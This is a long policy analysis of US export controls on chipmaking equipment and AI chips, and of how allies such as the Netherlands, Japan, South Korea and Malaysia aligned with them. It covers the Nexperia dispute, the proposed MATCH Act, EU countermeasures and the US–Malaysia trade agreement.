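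When BIS published its new equipment rules in December 2024, it explained that Chinese companies had continued to buy foreign machines made with American technology. The rules exempt 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and most of the rest of Europe, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia.

BIS exempted the 33 countries because they belonged to international export control bodies and had the legal authority to control the equipment. They did not have to show that they were using that authority in the same way as the United States, although people often describe the exemption as one for countries with equivalent controls. Only countries off the list had to meet a test of equivalence. The Netherlands and Japan kept their exemption even though their companies could still service machines in China.

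The Dutch extended their control list in September 2024 and again in April 2025, while Washington dropped the idea of requiring American licences for equipment shipped from the Netherlands and Japan. Drezner's work on sanctions suggests that a threat is most visible when it fails, but this one became public through leaks and the two sides then compromised. American officials may also have intended all along to exempt close allies and used the draft rule to get them to act sooner.

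The exemption has limits for companies. It depends on where a machine ships from as well as who makes it, and older FDPR rules for certain Chinese buyers, including Huawei, have no exemption for Japan, as Hamamoto notes. The December 2024 version of the zero threshold covered certain equipment only for named companies, but by August 2026 the threshold covered the same equipment for any factory in China that makes advanced logic or working memory chips.

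### South Korea: memory and factories in China

Korean equipment makers did not get the full exemption that Reuters had expected in July 2024. They need an American licence to ship the most advanced equipment from South Korea to China unless their government adopts equivalent controls. BIS gave South Korea better terms than Taiwan or Singapore for sales to the Chinese chip factories it had named. Only one category of equipment shipped from South Korea to those factories needs an American licence, and only if Korean law has no equivalent control on it. BIS also promised to consider licence applications case by case where a foreign competitor could sell a similar machine without an American licence.

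The December 2024 rule is stricter on high-bandwidth memory, covering any stack with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Exporters calculate this by dividing the stack's data rate by its area. A stack that delivers 300 gigabytes per second from 100 square millimetres has a density of 3, so it needs a licence. BIS noted that every stack then in production exceeded the threshold.

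BIS presumes that it will deny licences for Chinese companies. It made an exception for some stacks below 3.3. Memory makers from allied countries may send these stacks to approved packaging sites if they account for every unit and the finished product is not a restricted AI chip. The exception does little to help Chinese companies build advanced AI chips.

Allen and Goldston wrote that South Korea might win an exemption for both equipment and memory if it adopted equivalent controls. The BIS rule allows such an exemption only for equipment. Unless BIS changed the rule, Samsung and SK Hynix would still need American licences for memory, even if South Korea adopted identical controls.

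BIS did not explicitly explain the difference, but two reasons are likely. The Netherlands and Japan had already put much of the equipment on their own control lists, whereas South Korea had not yet applied its new powers to advanced chips. Exempting Korean exports would also have left Micron as the only major producer of this memory subject to the control, while the Chinese AI chip designers that BIS wanted to slow relied on imports.

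The dispute over Korean-owned factories in China involved Samsung, which makes storage chips in Xi'an, and SK Hynix, which makes memory in Wuxi and Dalian. When the United States restricted equipment for advanced chip factories in China in October 2022, it gave both companies permission to keep supplying their plants for a year. In October 2023 it replaced this with an open-ended authorisation, called validated end-user status, that let them bring in approved American equipment without separate licences.

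On 29 August 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw this status at the end of the year. It said it would license equipment to keep the plants running, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology. Reuters reported in December that Washington had approved annual licences for 2026. CSIS also mentions one-year waivers that let both companies import foreign DUV machines.

This is weak evidence that pressure produces alignment. BIS presented the withdrawal as closing a loophole that favoured foreign-owned factories over American companies, and did not publicly ask South Korea for a new export control in return. The annual licences give Washington more leverage, since Samsung and SK Hynix need permission each year to maintain factories that cost them billions of dollars. This also gives the companies a reason to build their next factory elsewhere, or to look for equipment that needs no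 American approval.

### Nexperia and the cost to the Netherlands

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes billions of simple chips for cars and household electronics, but no AI chips. The United States added its Chinese owner, Wingtech, to the Entity List in December 2024, but at first the listing did not extend to Nexperia.

BIS's Affiliates Rule of September 2025 changed that by extending the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties, as Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains. BIS added the stakes of listed owners together, so the rule would cover a company owned 30 percent by one listed company and 25 percent by another. Nexperia, which Wingtech wholly owned, needed an exemption to keep buying American goods freely.

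On 30 September, the day BIS published the rule, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a 1952 law on the availability of goods, which let him block or reverse decisions by Nexperia's management. In early October an Amsterdam court suspended the company's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, at the request of other Nexperia managers.

China responded on 4 October by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The company's Chinese management later told Yicai Global that about 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments came from its assembly and testing plant in Dongguan (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*). The plant packaged chips from wafers Nexperia had made in Europe, so neither half of the business could easily replace the other. Car manufacturers soon ran short of chips, and Honda shut down production in Mexico. Later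 that month Nexperia stopped sending wafers to Dongguan.

The dispute eased mainly because of a wider agreement between the United States and China. In November 2025 the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, a period that the Bureau of Industry and Security has since extended, and China again allowed exports of Nexperia's chips for civilian use. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. China had thus retaliated against the Netherlands for a decision connected to an American rule that the United States then suspended.

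Accounts differ on how closely the two were connected. Karremans said the Netherlands acted without American involvement, on evidence that Zhang was moving technology and production to China. The Amsterdam court supported part of this account when it ruled that there were well-founded reasons to doubt that Nexperia had been properly managed. But court documents released in October showed that American officials had told the Dutch foreign ministry in June that Zhang would almost certainly have to leave for Nexperia to get an exemption. CSIS concludes that American pressure "led in part" to the intervention, which fits both sets of evidence.

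Those documents, which became public only because of a lawsuit, are a reason for caution about the earlier decisions. For the EUV licence, the 2023 understanding and the 2024 extension, outsiders rely on ministers' public explanations and press interviews with unnamed officials. A Dutch minister has good reason to present a decision as independent, while an American official may want credit for it. Nobody can observe what a government would have done without American pressure. The Dutch and Japanese decisions of 2023 also came from the same talks, so they do not count as two separate tests of American pressure.

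The Nexperia dispute outlasted the agreement between Washington and Beijing. In July, the Chinese and Dutch governments agreed to help the companies settle it through consultation (Wang (2026), *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*). The companies went on to sue each other instead. Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan, about $1.1 billion, from Nexperia and others for carrying out what it calls discriminatory Dutch measures (Zhang (2026), *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, which it accuses of building a rival supply chain in China (Li (2026), *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*).

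Nexperia's Chinese arm seems to have become less dependent on Europe. It began looking for other sources of wafers in late 2025, and its top executive said in August 2026 that it had reached mass production on 12-inch wafers within 11 months of the cut-off. This claim, reported in the state newspaper China Daily (Zhang, 2026, *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*), does not show whether the new chips match the old ones in quality or cost.

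In November 2026 a Dutch court ordered Wingtech not to interfere while court-appointed officials asked investors about buying a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. Wingtech says the officials have proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest of the group, but the officials deny planning to divide the company, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

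## The MATCH Act: a deadline for allies written into law

Since December 2024, the Netherlands and Japan have decided for themselves whether their companies may ship most chipmaking equipment to China. The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) would let them keep that power only if they used it to refuse the sales Congress wants stopped. Republicans and Democrats introduced the bill in the House on 2 April 2026 and in the Senate on 13 April. A version of it is in the annual defence bill that congressional leaders released on 8 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). As of 9 December 2026, neither chamber had voted on the new text.

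### The timetable in the April House bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) gives the work to the Secretary of State and the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, in coordination with the Defense and Energy departments. If it became law on 31 December 2026, the main dates would be:

1. **1 March 2027 (60 days).** Officials send Congress a list of chokepoints, meaning equipment that China cannot yet make in high volume and to the standard of the market leader. They also list the Chinese facilities they want to cut off.
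2. **31 March 2027 (90 days).** They brief Congress on their talks with allies, name the countries that have not adopted the American controls, and assess what incentives might persuade them.
3. **30 May 2027 (150 days).** They certify that every supplier ally has matched the controls, or send Congress a list of those that have not. By the same date they must apply the controls to American equipment.
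4. **After that.** They must write regulations extending American controls to equipment from the countries on the list. The bill gives no separate date for these regulations.

The bill defines an ally as any country that makes the listed equipment or its components and is not an adversary. Germany could qualify because Zeiss and Trumpf supply components to ASML.

Officials may extend the 150-day deadline once, by up to 90 days, which in this example would move it to 28 August 2027. They would have to certify that the delay serves American security despite the risk of stockpiling, and that an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls. The Secretaries of Defense and Energy would have to agree. Even without an extension, Chinese factories would have five months' notice, and they used a similar interval in 2023 to stockpile.

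### What an ally would have to adopt

An ally would have to require licences for exports of the listed equipment to anywhere in China, and refuse them. The list must include every immersion DUV machine, whatever its performance, and certain tools for making stacked and storage memory, such as those that etch and fill the vertical connections between layers of chips. The Dutch already require licences for ASML's immersion machines but can grant them. Under the House bill, they would have to refuse a licence even for a Chinese factory making simple chips for cars.

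Much stricter rules would apply to certain facilities, including Chinese plants that make advanced chips and any plant that has ever belonged to companies such as Huawei, Hua Hong or a Chinese maker of chip equipment. The ban would cover almost any product that American law can reach, including ordinary components for Chinese toolmakers, which the allies' 2023 rules did not specifically control. The House text also includes firms that have a joint venture or research agreement with one of the named companies. Read literally, it does not require those firms' plants to be in China.

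The bill sets the threshold for American content at zero. A Japanese cleaning machine that sells for $5 million and contains one controlled American valve worth $200 would be subject to American law, even though the American share is 0.004 percent, far below the usual 25 percent threshold. One chip would also be enough, as it already is for some equipment under the December 2024 rules.

The servicing ban may matter as much as the ban on sales, since it affects machines that Chinese factories already own. It covers in-person and remote work at the listed facilities, including repairs, software updates, training and sharing good maintenance practice. If any ally failed to match, American officials would have to require a licence for all such work and refuse to grant one. The wording does not limit this to engineers from the country that failed.

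Foreign companies could keep supplying plants they already own and operate in China. The Samsung and SK Hynix factories there appear to qualify for this exemption. New plants would not, and an existing plant would lose the exemption if its owner sold it to a Chinese company. The exemption makes the bill much less burdensome for South Korea, although the two companies would still need annual American licences.

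If an ally matched the controls later, American officials "may" end their own restrictions on its equipment, but they "shall" restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has since weakened its rules. An ally that missed the deadline would therefore have less reason to comply, because complying would not guarantee relief. The whole Act would expire after five years.

### The Senate bill and the December text

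The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) has the same 150-day deadline but gives diplomacy more weight. It calls an agreement with positive incentives "the best and most sustainable path to alignment". Before extending American controls to an ally's equipment, officials would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy with that country and that further delay would materially harm American security. An administration that wanted more time could decline to certify either point.

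The Senate bill also defines when China has caught up. Chinese toolmakers would have to be able to supply 75 percent of demand from the countries of concern, and advanced chipmakers elsewhere would have to consider the Chinese tool as good as the market leader's. If those countries needed 100 etching machines a year and Chinese companies could make 60, the machines would stay on the list. If Chinese companies could make 80 and the quality was good enough, the machines could come off, unless the bill named them specifically. Both bills consider only whether China has caught up by the day the Act becomes law, so a later Chinese breakthrough would not by itself free allied companies to compete.

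The Senate version is stricter on American content. The House bill counts only controlled American parts, but the Senate bill leaves out the word "controlled", so an ordinary American screw could be enough.

The defence bill takes its expiry date from the House version. Stan (2026) reported in *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* that the House and Senate had released separate drafts of the defence bill with identical language on export controls. The table compares that language with the April bills.

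| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | Defence bill, 8 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days, plus one extension of up to 90 | Same | 150 days |
| When American controls extend to an ally's equipment | The ally is on the list of countries that have not matched | Officials certify that diplomacy with that country has failed | The ally has not matched by the deadline |
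| Servicing at listed Chinese plants | Licence required, and officials refuse it | Same, for work under the ally's jurisdiction | Licence required |
| Existing foreign-owned plants in China | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Expiry | Five years | None | Five years |

Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, said the December text was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in several critical tools that allies may currently export to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Much of its effect would depend on how officials handled servicing licences, because requiring companies to apply for a licence is far weaker than requiring officials to refuse it.

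Two other measures accompany the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would order the Commerce Department to refuse licences to export the most powerful AI chips to companies in China. McGuire said this would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China for 18 months. The Chip Security Act would give the department a year to start requiring proof, such as audits or location checks, that smugglers had not diverted chips sold abroad.

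The House had passed an earlier version of the defence bill in July by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The export measures needed separate agreement, and Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker who had to approve them, did so on 3 December. Hours before the defence bill came out with the MATCH Act in it, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, still thought the Act was too broad and might be delayed until 2027.

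### The supporters' case

Supporters can point to almost four years of partial alignment. The Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023 left out servicing and did not single out Chinese toolmakers. According to the House bill, adversaries are "exploiting gaps" in the existing system. Representative Michael Baumgartner, who introduced the bill, said it would stop the "world's most advanced microchip manufacturing equipment from being sold to China".

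They also have a strong argument about fairness, because ASML and Tokyo Electron can take servicing work that American toolmakers have to refuse. Both April bills list a "level global playing field" among their aims, and both would tighten the rules for American companies too. Washington would therefore bear some of the cost it asks of its allies, as Martin's research on sanctions suggests it needs to.

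Supporters can also say that a deadline makes allies take diplomacy seriously. In 2024 Washington threatened to use the FDPR against allied toolmakers and then exempted them, so an ally might reasonably expect it to drop the next threat too. A statute should raise *q*, the probability in the earlier example that Washington would carry out its threat, because officials would have to break the law to drop it. The annual reports to Congress and the 60-day rule for restoring controls would also make it harder for an ally to announce a rule and then quietly license the sales.

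Neither version of the bill offers allies money, lower tariffs or any other benefit in return, though the House version calls for officials to assess incentives and the Senate version describes them favorably. This omission is a weakness by the supporters' own reasoning, since a small incentive would lower the *q* needed for an ally to agree.

### The opponents' case

The Dutch government told Politico in November that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten later called it "extremely ill-advised and, furthermore, unnecessary" because rules and agreements already existed. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma flew to Washington on 9 December for two days of talks with officials and lawmakers. The Associated Press called the trip a last-ditch effort (ABC News, 2026, *Dutch minister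 heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban*).

Jetten's point about existing rules only partly answers the supporters, and so does EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič's claim that European controls have no leakage. Leakage means that goods reach a buyer the rules forbid, but Congress mainly objects to sales and repairs that European rules allow.

The sovereignty argument is harder to dismiss. The Netherlands may agree that China should not have a particular machine and still object to an American official making that decision. It may also doubt that concessions would gain it anything lasting, because Washington asked for more after each earlier Dutch restriction. A government that expects further demands has a reason to refuse early, much as Drezner's theory predicts for rivals.

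ASML warned Dutch members of parliament that the curbs could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation, according to Stan. China's halt to Nexperia's exports in 2025 showed how it might retaliate. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported Beijing's objections to the three export measures in July.

ASML's direct loss may be smaller than the dispute suggests. The research firm Morningstar thought the bill could threaten €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's sales in China, but that it could redirect most of that demand elsewhere. Japanese companies such as Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron are exposed too, although public opposition has come mainly from Europe.

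### Why an ally might wait instead of matching

A tariff punishes an ally for refusing to adopt a control. The MATCH Act would impose much the same control on the ally's companies even if the ally refused. The ally would lose the sales either way, so its choice would depend on who issues the licences and whom Beijing blames.

In the earlier example, an ally that matches the American controls loses 4 from giving up the sales and 3 from Chinese retaliation, for a total of 7. If it refuses and Washington acts, it still loses the 4, plus perhaps 1 for giving up control over licensing. If Beijing blames Washington and the ally loses only 1 more from retaliation, the total is 6, so refusing is better even if the ally is certain that Washington will act. If Beijing retaliates as hard as it would have if the ally had matched, the total is 8, and the ally will match only if it thinks the chance of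 American action is above 87.5 percent.

The Nexperia case leaves uncertain how Beijing would react, because in that case the Dutch government made its own decision. But a Dutch minister who had publicly opposed the MATCH Act could blame it for refused sales, much as Japan once blamed CoCom. The Act could therefore reduce China's supply of equipment while making the Netherlands less willing to adopt American policy as its own.

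The MATCH Act would also give Washington a practical way to act without Dutch help. Besides claiming authority over ASML's machines, officials could restrict how foreign companies use essential American components. They might let Cymer, ASML's San Diego subsidiary, keep supplying light sources on condition that none went into machines for China. That condition would be more credible than a threat to cut off the supply, but it would still depend on ASML complying, which European governments could try to prevent.

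### American chip sales to China

Allies can object that Congress would be telling them to refuse equipment sales to China while the administration approves sales of AI chips. Supporters can reply that a chip gives China a fixed amount of computing power that becomes outdated in a few years, and Washington can stop selling the next one, whereas a lithography machine lets China make its own chips for a decade or more. They can add that Congress is also trying to restrain the administration, through the AI Overwatch Act in the same package. Lawmakers had reason to want fixed rules. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were already pressing Trump over his dealings with Xi Jinping when the two leaders met in September.

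That reply is weaker because the Blackwell ban would last at least 18 months, while allies would face the equipment controls for five years. If an ally gave up its equipment sales in 2027, Nvidia could resume selling its best chips in China in 2028.

### How Europe could respond

The European Union has two laws for disputes of this kind. The newer one is the Anti-Coercion Instrument, Regulation 2023/2675, which took effect in December 2023. It defines economic coercion as using or threatening measures that affect trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a policy. The MATCH Act fits this description closely because it calls for officials to seek allied controls and sets out what happens if allies don't adopt them. Washington could answer that it is only controlling its own technology for security reasons.

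The procedure has several stages:

1. The European Commission examines the foreign measure, normally for no more than four months.
2. If it finds coercion, it asks the member states to confirm this. They normally have eight to ten weeks and decide by qualified majority, so the Netherlands could not trigger the instrument alone and no single country could block it.
3. The Commission tries to persuade the foreign government to stop.
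4. If that fails, the Commission can propose countermeasures, such as tariffs, limits on American services or exclusion from public contracts. Member states vote on these in a committee.

The first two stages could take about six months, longer than the 150 days in the MATCH Act. Because the instrument also covers threats, the Commission would not have to wait for the first American regulation. Other member states would still have to risk a trade conflict over machines that mostly come from one Dutch company, while Washington is already proposing new tariffs on the EU.

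The older law is the blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, which the EU adopted in response to American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The Commission can add a foreign law to the statute's annex unless the European Parliament or the member states object within two months, a period they can extend. Once a law is listed, European companies must not comply with it. They can sue to recover losses caused by its application, and European courts will not enforce foreign judgments based on it. A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply if disobeying would seriously damage its interests.

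ASML would be in a similar position to John Brown in 1982, with one government forbidding what another required. The statute could stop a Dutch court from enforcing an American judgment against ASML, but it could not replace Cymer's light sources. The EU updated the statute in 2018 after the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran, and many large European companies left Iran anyway because they needed the American market. Adding the MATCH Act to the laws the statute covers would make a political point, but ASML would probably ask for permission to comply with the Act.

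Up to 9 December, the Commission's only reported response was criticism, although DutchReview's *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML* described a Dutch campaign for support in Brussels. The anti-coercion procedure could help even if it never led to countermeasures, because an open investigation would give American officials another reason to settle.

### Whether the administration would carry it out

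If Congress passes the bill, the Netherlands could still ask the administration not to enforce it. Sebastian Reyn, ASML's head of geopolitical affairs, told Dutch members of parliament on 9 December that the bill would not necessarily be implemented if it passed. He said in Nieuws.nl's *ASML en de Match Act* (2026) that the decision would first rest with the administration, and the Act itself calls for consultation with partners.

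The April texts support part of this view. Both versions instruct officials to write regulations and would not directly forbid ASML to sell anything. Until those regulations exist, ASML would break no American rule by shipping a machine that current rules allow. The lack of a deadline for the regulations on allied equipment would make delay easier. Officials could also accept weaker allied rules as having "the same practical effect" as the American ones.

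Forcing them to act would be difficult, because the House bill applies a section of the Export Control Reform Act that exempts export control decisions from the usual procedures for judicial review. Trump has also shown he will decline to enforce a law he finds inconvenient. In 2025 he repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban. He has a similar motive here, because his government has suspended other export restrictions as part of its truce with Beijing.

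But a promise not to enforce the Act would give the Netherlands little security. Trump could withdraw it in the next trade dispute, and the Act would still be in force when his successor takes office in January 2029. ASML would have to plan production and its service contracts in China without knowing when the rules might be enforced. Officials would also have to certify in an annual report to Congress that the sales need a licence and that applicants will not get one.

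Under the Battle Act of 1951, presidents could keep making exceptions for allies that had shipped most kinds of embargoed goods. The April versions of the MATCH Act allow only one 90-day delay, so an administration that wanted to spare the Netherlands for longer would have to either ignore the law or certify that weaker Dutch rules were good enough.

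## Trade agreements that exchange lower tariffs for aligned export controls

The MATCH Act would impose one deadline on every supplier ally. The Trump administration had already tried negotiating with countries individually, offering tariff relief in return for written promises on export controls. Malaysia, a host and transit country for AI chips, made one of the most explicit of these promises. On 26 October 2025, Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia had not ratified it by July 2026, and there was no sign by early December that it had since.

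### What each side promised

In April 2025 Trump announced a "reciprocal" tariff of 24 percent on Malaysian goods. He later raised it to 25 percent and then cut it to 19 percent before the two countries signed their trade agreement. The US Trade Representative's fact sheet *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* confirms that the United States would "maintain" the 19 percent rate and charge no reciprocal tariff on certain listed products. The list covered 1,711 products, including electronics, rubber and palm oil derivatives, according to The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns* (2025).

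Since Malaysia already had the 19 percent rate, its main gains were the exemptions and some protection against a higher tariff. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry said that without a deal it expected a tariff of at least 24 percent, no exemptions, and a risk of high Section 232 duties on chips. Semiconductors made up more than a quarter of Malaysia's exports to the United States in 2024, at RM56.2 billion.

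In return for tariff relief, Malaysia agreed to lower duties on American goods, not to impose discriminatory taxes on American digital companies, to ban imports made with forced labour, and to facilitate about $70 billion of investment in the United States over ten years. Export controls took up one article of a long agreement, so nobody can say how much of the tariff relief the United States gave in exchange for that article.

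### The clauses on alignment

Most of the public argument in Malaysia was about Article 5.1, which deals with imports. If the United States restricts imports from a third country on economic or national security grounds, it intends to notify Malaysia. To address a shared concern, Malaysia must then adopt a measure with "equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timetable with the United States. For example, if the United States put a 50 percent tariff on Chinese memory chips, Malaysia might have to tax or limit imports of the same chips. That could raise costs for Malaysian electronics factories, but it would not keep any hardware out of China.

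Article 5.2 is the relevant provision for AI chips. Its first paragraph requires Malaysia, through its domestic regulatory process, to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". Malaysia must also ensure that its companies do not backfill or undermine those controls. *America's AI Action Plan* had asked allies to do nearly the same thing three months earlier.

It is unclear whether "in force" refers to the controls in place at signing or to whatever controls the United States has at any given time. On the second reading, Malaysia would have had to follow the United States in loosening controls in January 2026 and tightening them in November 2026. It is also unclear what alignment means for a country that hosts data centres. An American company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned firm in Malaysia. For Malaysia that delivery is an import,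 which an ordinary export control does not cover, so Malaysia might need a new kind of law to copy the American rule.

The second paragraph of Article 5.2 is weaker. It requires Malaysia to cooperate, consistent with its own laws, "with a view to restricting" its nationals' transactions with parties on the Entity List and American sanctions lists. The article covers transactions in general, so it could apply to buying from a company such as Huawei as well as selling to it.

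The fourth paragraph contains the inducement. If the United States decides that Malaysia is cooperating on shared security issues, it "may" take this into account in administering its export controls and investment reviews. This could mean easier access to AI chips, but the United States has no obligation to provide it. In November 2026, BIS nonetheless applied its new licence requirement for AI chips to Malaysia. Malaysia could hardly call that a breach, because it had not ratified the agreement and the paragraph promises no particular treatment.

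The United States kept several ways to bring tariffs back. Under Article 5.3, if Malaysia signs a new bilateral trade agreement that jeopardises "essential U.S. interests" and consultations fail, the United States may end its agreement with Malaysia and restore the tariff of April 2025. Article 7.4 allows either country to impose additional tariffs in response to unfair trade or import surges, or for national security. It also allows either country to act under its own law if it believes the other has broken the agreement, after consultations "when practicable". Either side can withdraw with 180 days' notice, and there is no tribunal to settle disputes.

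These articles are good evidence of what Malaysia was willing to sign, but they reveal little about enforcement. Article 5.2 sets no deadline and does not require inspections, reports on licences or penalties for smugglers. By contrast, the agreement gives Malaysia two years after it enters into force to adopt the ban on goods made with forced labour. A Malaysian government could easily have delayed aligning its export controls.

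### Sovereignty and the ministry's interpretation

Malaysia has long tried to stay neutral between Washington and Beijing, so the alignment clauses were controversial at home. Hassan Karim, a member of parliament from Anwar's own party, called the deal "an act of surrender". Azmin Ali, an opposition politician and former trade minister, said Article 5.1 would force Malaysia to block Chinese or Russian imports whenever Washington did. Tengku Zafrul Aziz, the trade minister who negotiated the agreement, told parliament it was "the best possible outcome" and that Malaysia would act only where both countries shared a concern.

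MITI's explanation goes further than the text of Article 5.1 supports. The ministry wrote that the two governments must hold discussions before deciding on any action, and that Malaysia does not have to comply if its own interests are unaffected. The article does refer to a "shared" concern, which Azmin's account leaves out. But Malaysia's duty begins when it receives the American notification, and the article leaves only the timetable to be agreed. In *Malaysia's Trump Tariff Deal Part II*, an analysis for the Khazanah Research Institute in Kuala Lumpur, Yin (2025) argued that Malaysia would in practice have to persuade the United States that it did not share the concern.

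The ministry said that under Article 5.2 Malaysia had "merely" agreed to cooperate on sensitive goods, and that any implementation would be subject to Malaysian law. It did not mention the duty to align with unilateral American controls or to prevent backfilling. That duty has no exception for concerns Malaysia does not share.

The ministry can rely on the phrase "through its domestic regulatory process", which leaves Malaysian officials to write and apply the rules. But Malaysia may still have to keep the promise, even if it can choose how. Yin made a similar point about another clause, which Malaysia must carry out "in accordance with its domestic laws and regulations". Yin argued that if Malaysia lacked a suitable law, it could still be expected to pass one.

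A second paper from the same institute was more favourable to the agreement. Badrul Hisham (2025), in *Strengthening Strategic Trade Governance in the Semiconductor Age*, argued that credible export controls would help Malaysia attract chip companies, which increasingly want to invest where the risk of diversion is low. If so, Malaysia has a commercial reason to enforce controls even without a tariff threat. The argument is more convincing for multinational chip firms than for data centre operators that could lose business from Chinese customers.

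Yin thought the exact wording mattered less than how much non-compliance Washington would tolerate, since Washington could withdraw the benefits at any time. Samirul Ariff Othman, a Malaysian consultant, said of Trump's trade deals, "Everyone signs because it is cheaper to sign than to be sanctioned."

### Similar clauses in other agreements

Cambodia's agreement appears to come from the same template as Malaysia's. According to Yin, these were the only two of Trump's new trade deals available in full by mid-November 2025. Cambodia must also copy American import restrictions, but its agreement doesn't mention a shared concern and instead requires it to do so in a way that "does not infringe on Cambodia's sovereign interests". Yin read this as limiting how Cambodia complies without giving it a right to refuse. Cambodia did get better terms on unfair practices by foreign-owned companies, which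 it must act against only when the United States asks.

The European Union made a looser commitment in a joint statement with the United States in August 2025. It said it planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones, to prevent leakage to "destinations of concern". The United States said it would try to make exports of AI chips to Europe easier once those requirements were in place. The statement was a political framework, so it gave the United States no legal claim against the Dutch government when they later argued over ASML.

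| Provision | Main commitment | Strength of the wording | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, Article 5.1(1) | Match American import restrictions on third countries | "Shall", where there is a shared concern; both sides can agree a timetable | Signed October 2025; unratified in July 2026 |
| Malaysia, Article 5.2(1) | Align with all unilateral American export controls and prevent backfilling | "Shall", through Malaysia's own regulatory process; no deadline | Same |
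| Malaysia, Article 5.2(2) | Help restrict dealings with parties on American blacklists | "Shall cooperate", consistent with domestic law | Same |
| Cambodia, Article 5.1(1) | Match American import restrictions on third countries | Obligatory, in a way that respects Cambodia's sovereign interests | Text of a binding agreement, 2025 |
| Cambodia, Article 5.1(2) | Act against unfair practices by foreign-owned companies | Obligatory when the United States asks | Same |
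| European Union, joint statement | Adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones | A stated plan | Political framework, August 2025 |

Malaysia's promise on export controls is worded more firmly than the EU's, but the EU includes the Netherlands, whose cooperation has a far greater effect on China's supply. Malaysia's main contribution would be to stop other countries' chips from passing through its territory.

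### After the Supreme Court ruling

The agreement lost its legal basis in February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the IEEPA tariffs, including the reciprocal ones. Yin had warned three months earlier that such a ruling could void the deal. The threat in Article 5.3 to restore the April 2025 tariff also lost force, because Trump had imposed that tariff under the same law.

Malaysian ministers then gave conflicting accounts of whether the agreement still existed. On 15 March Zafrul's successor, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared it "null and void". The government retreated from that declaration the next day and reaffirmed it on 17 March, according to CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia*, which noted that Malaysia would be the first country to walk away from a trade deal with Trump. The Star's *ART is 'null and void', Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026) quoted Johari as saying,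 "It is not on hold. It is no longer there". But Free Malaysia Today's *No US notice on trade deal despite court ruling, says Johari* (2026) reported that he also said Washington had sent no official notice of cancellation. Neither government is known to have used the agreement's termination procedure.

By July, Johari was discussing ratification again. He promised assessments and consultations with members of parliament before the government decided (The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026)). Malaysia had little reason to hurry, because its trade with the United States had grown by 10.1 percent in the first four months of the year without ratification. Strong demand for chips may explain much of that growth.

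Malaysia had also received a lower tariff without ratifying the agreement. When Trump imposed the Section 301 duties over forced labour on 24 July, Malaysia was one of 17 economies charged 10 percent, while others paid 12.5 percent (The Star's *Malaysia among 17 economies subject to lower 10% US Section 301 tariff* (2026)). The 10 percent rate was well below the 19 percent in the agreement, though exporters who had been promised a zero rate might still be worse off.

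*Why Malaysia's 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* (Yusof, 2026) reported that Malaysia's lower July rate depended on planned forced-labour reforms. Malaysia had two years to meet these commitments (Malaysiakini, *Forced labour*, 2026), the same period as in the 2025 agreement, so parts of that agreement may have survived in practice even though the whole had not taken effect. There is no evidence that Malaysia's export controls affected the rate, and a discount of 2.5 percentage points would in any case be a small reward for turning away data centre customers.

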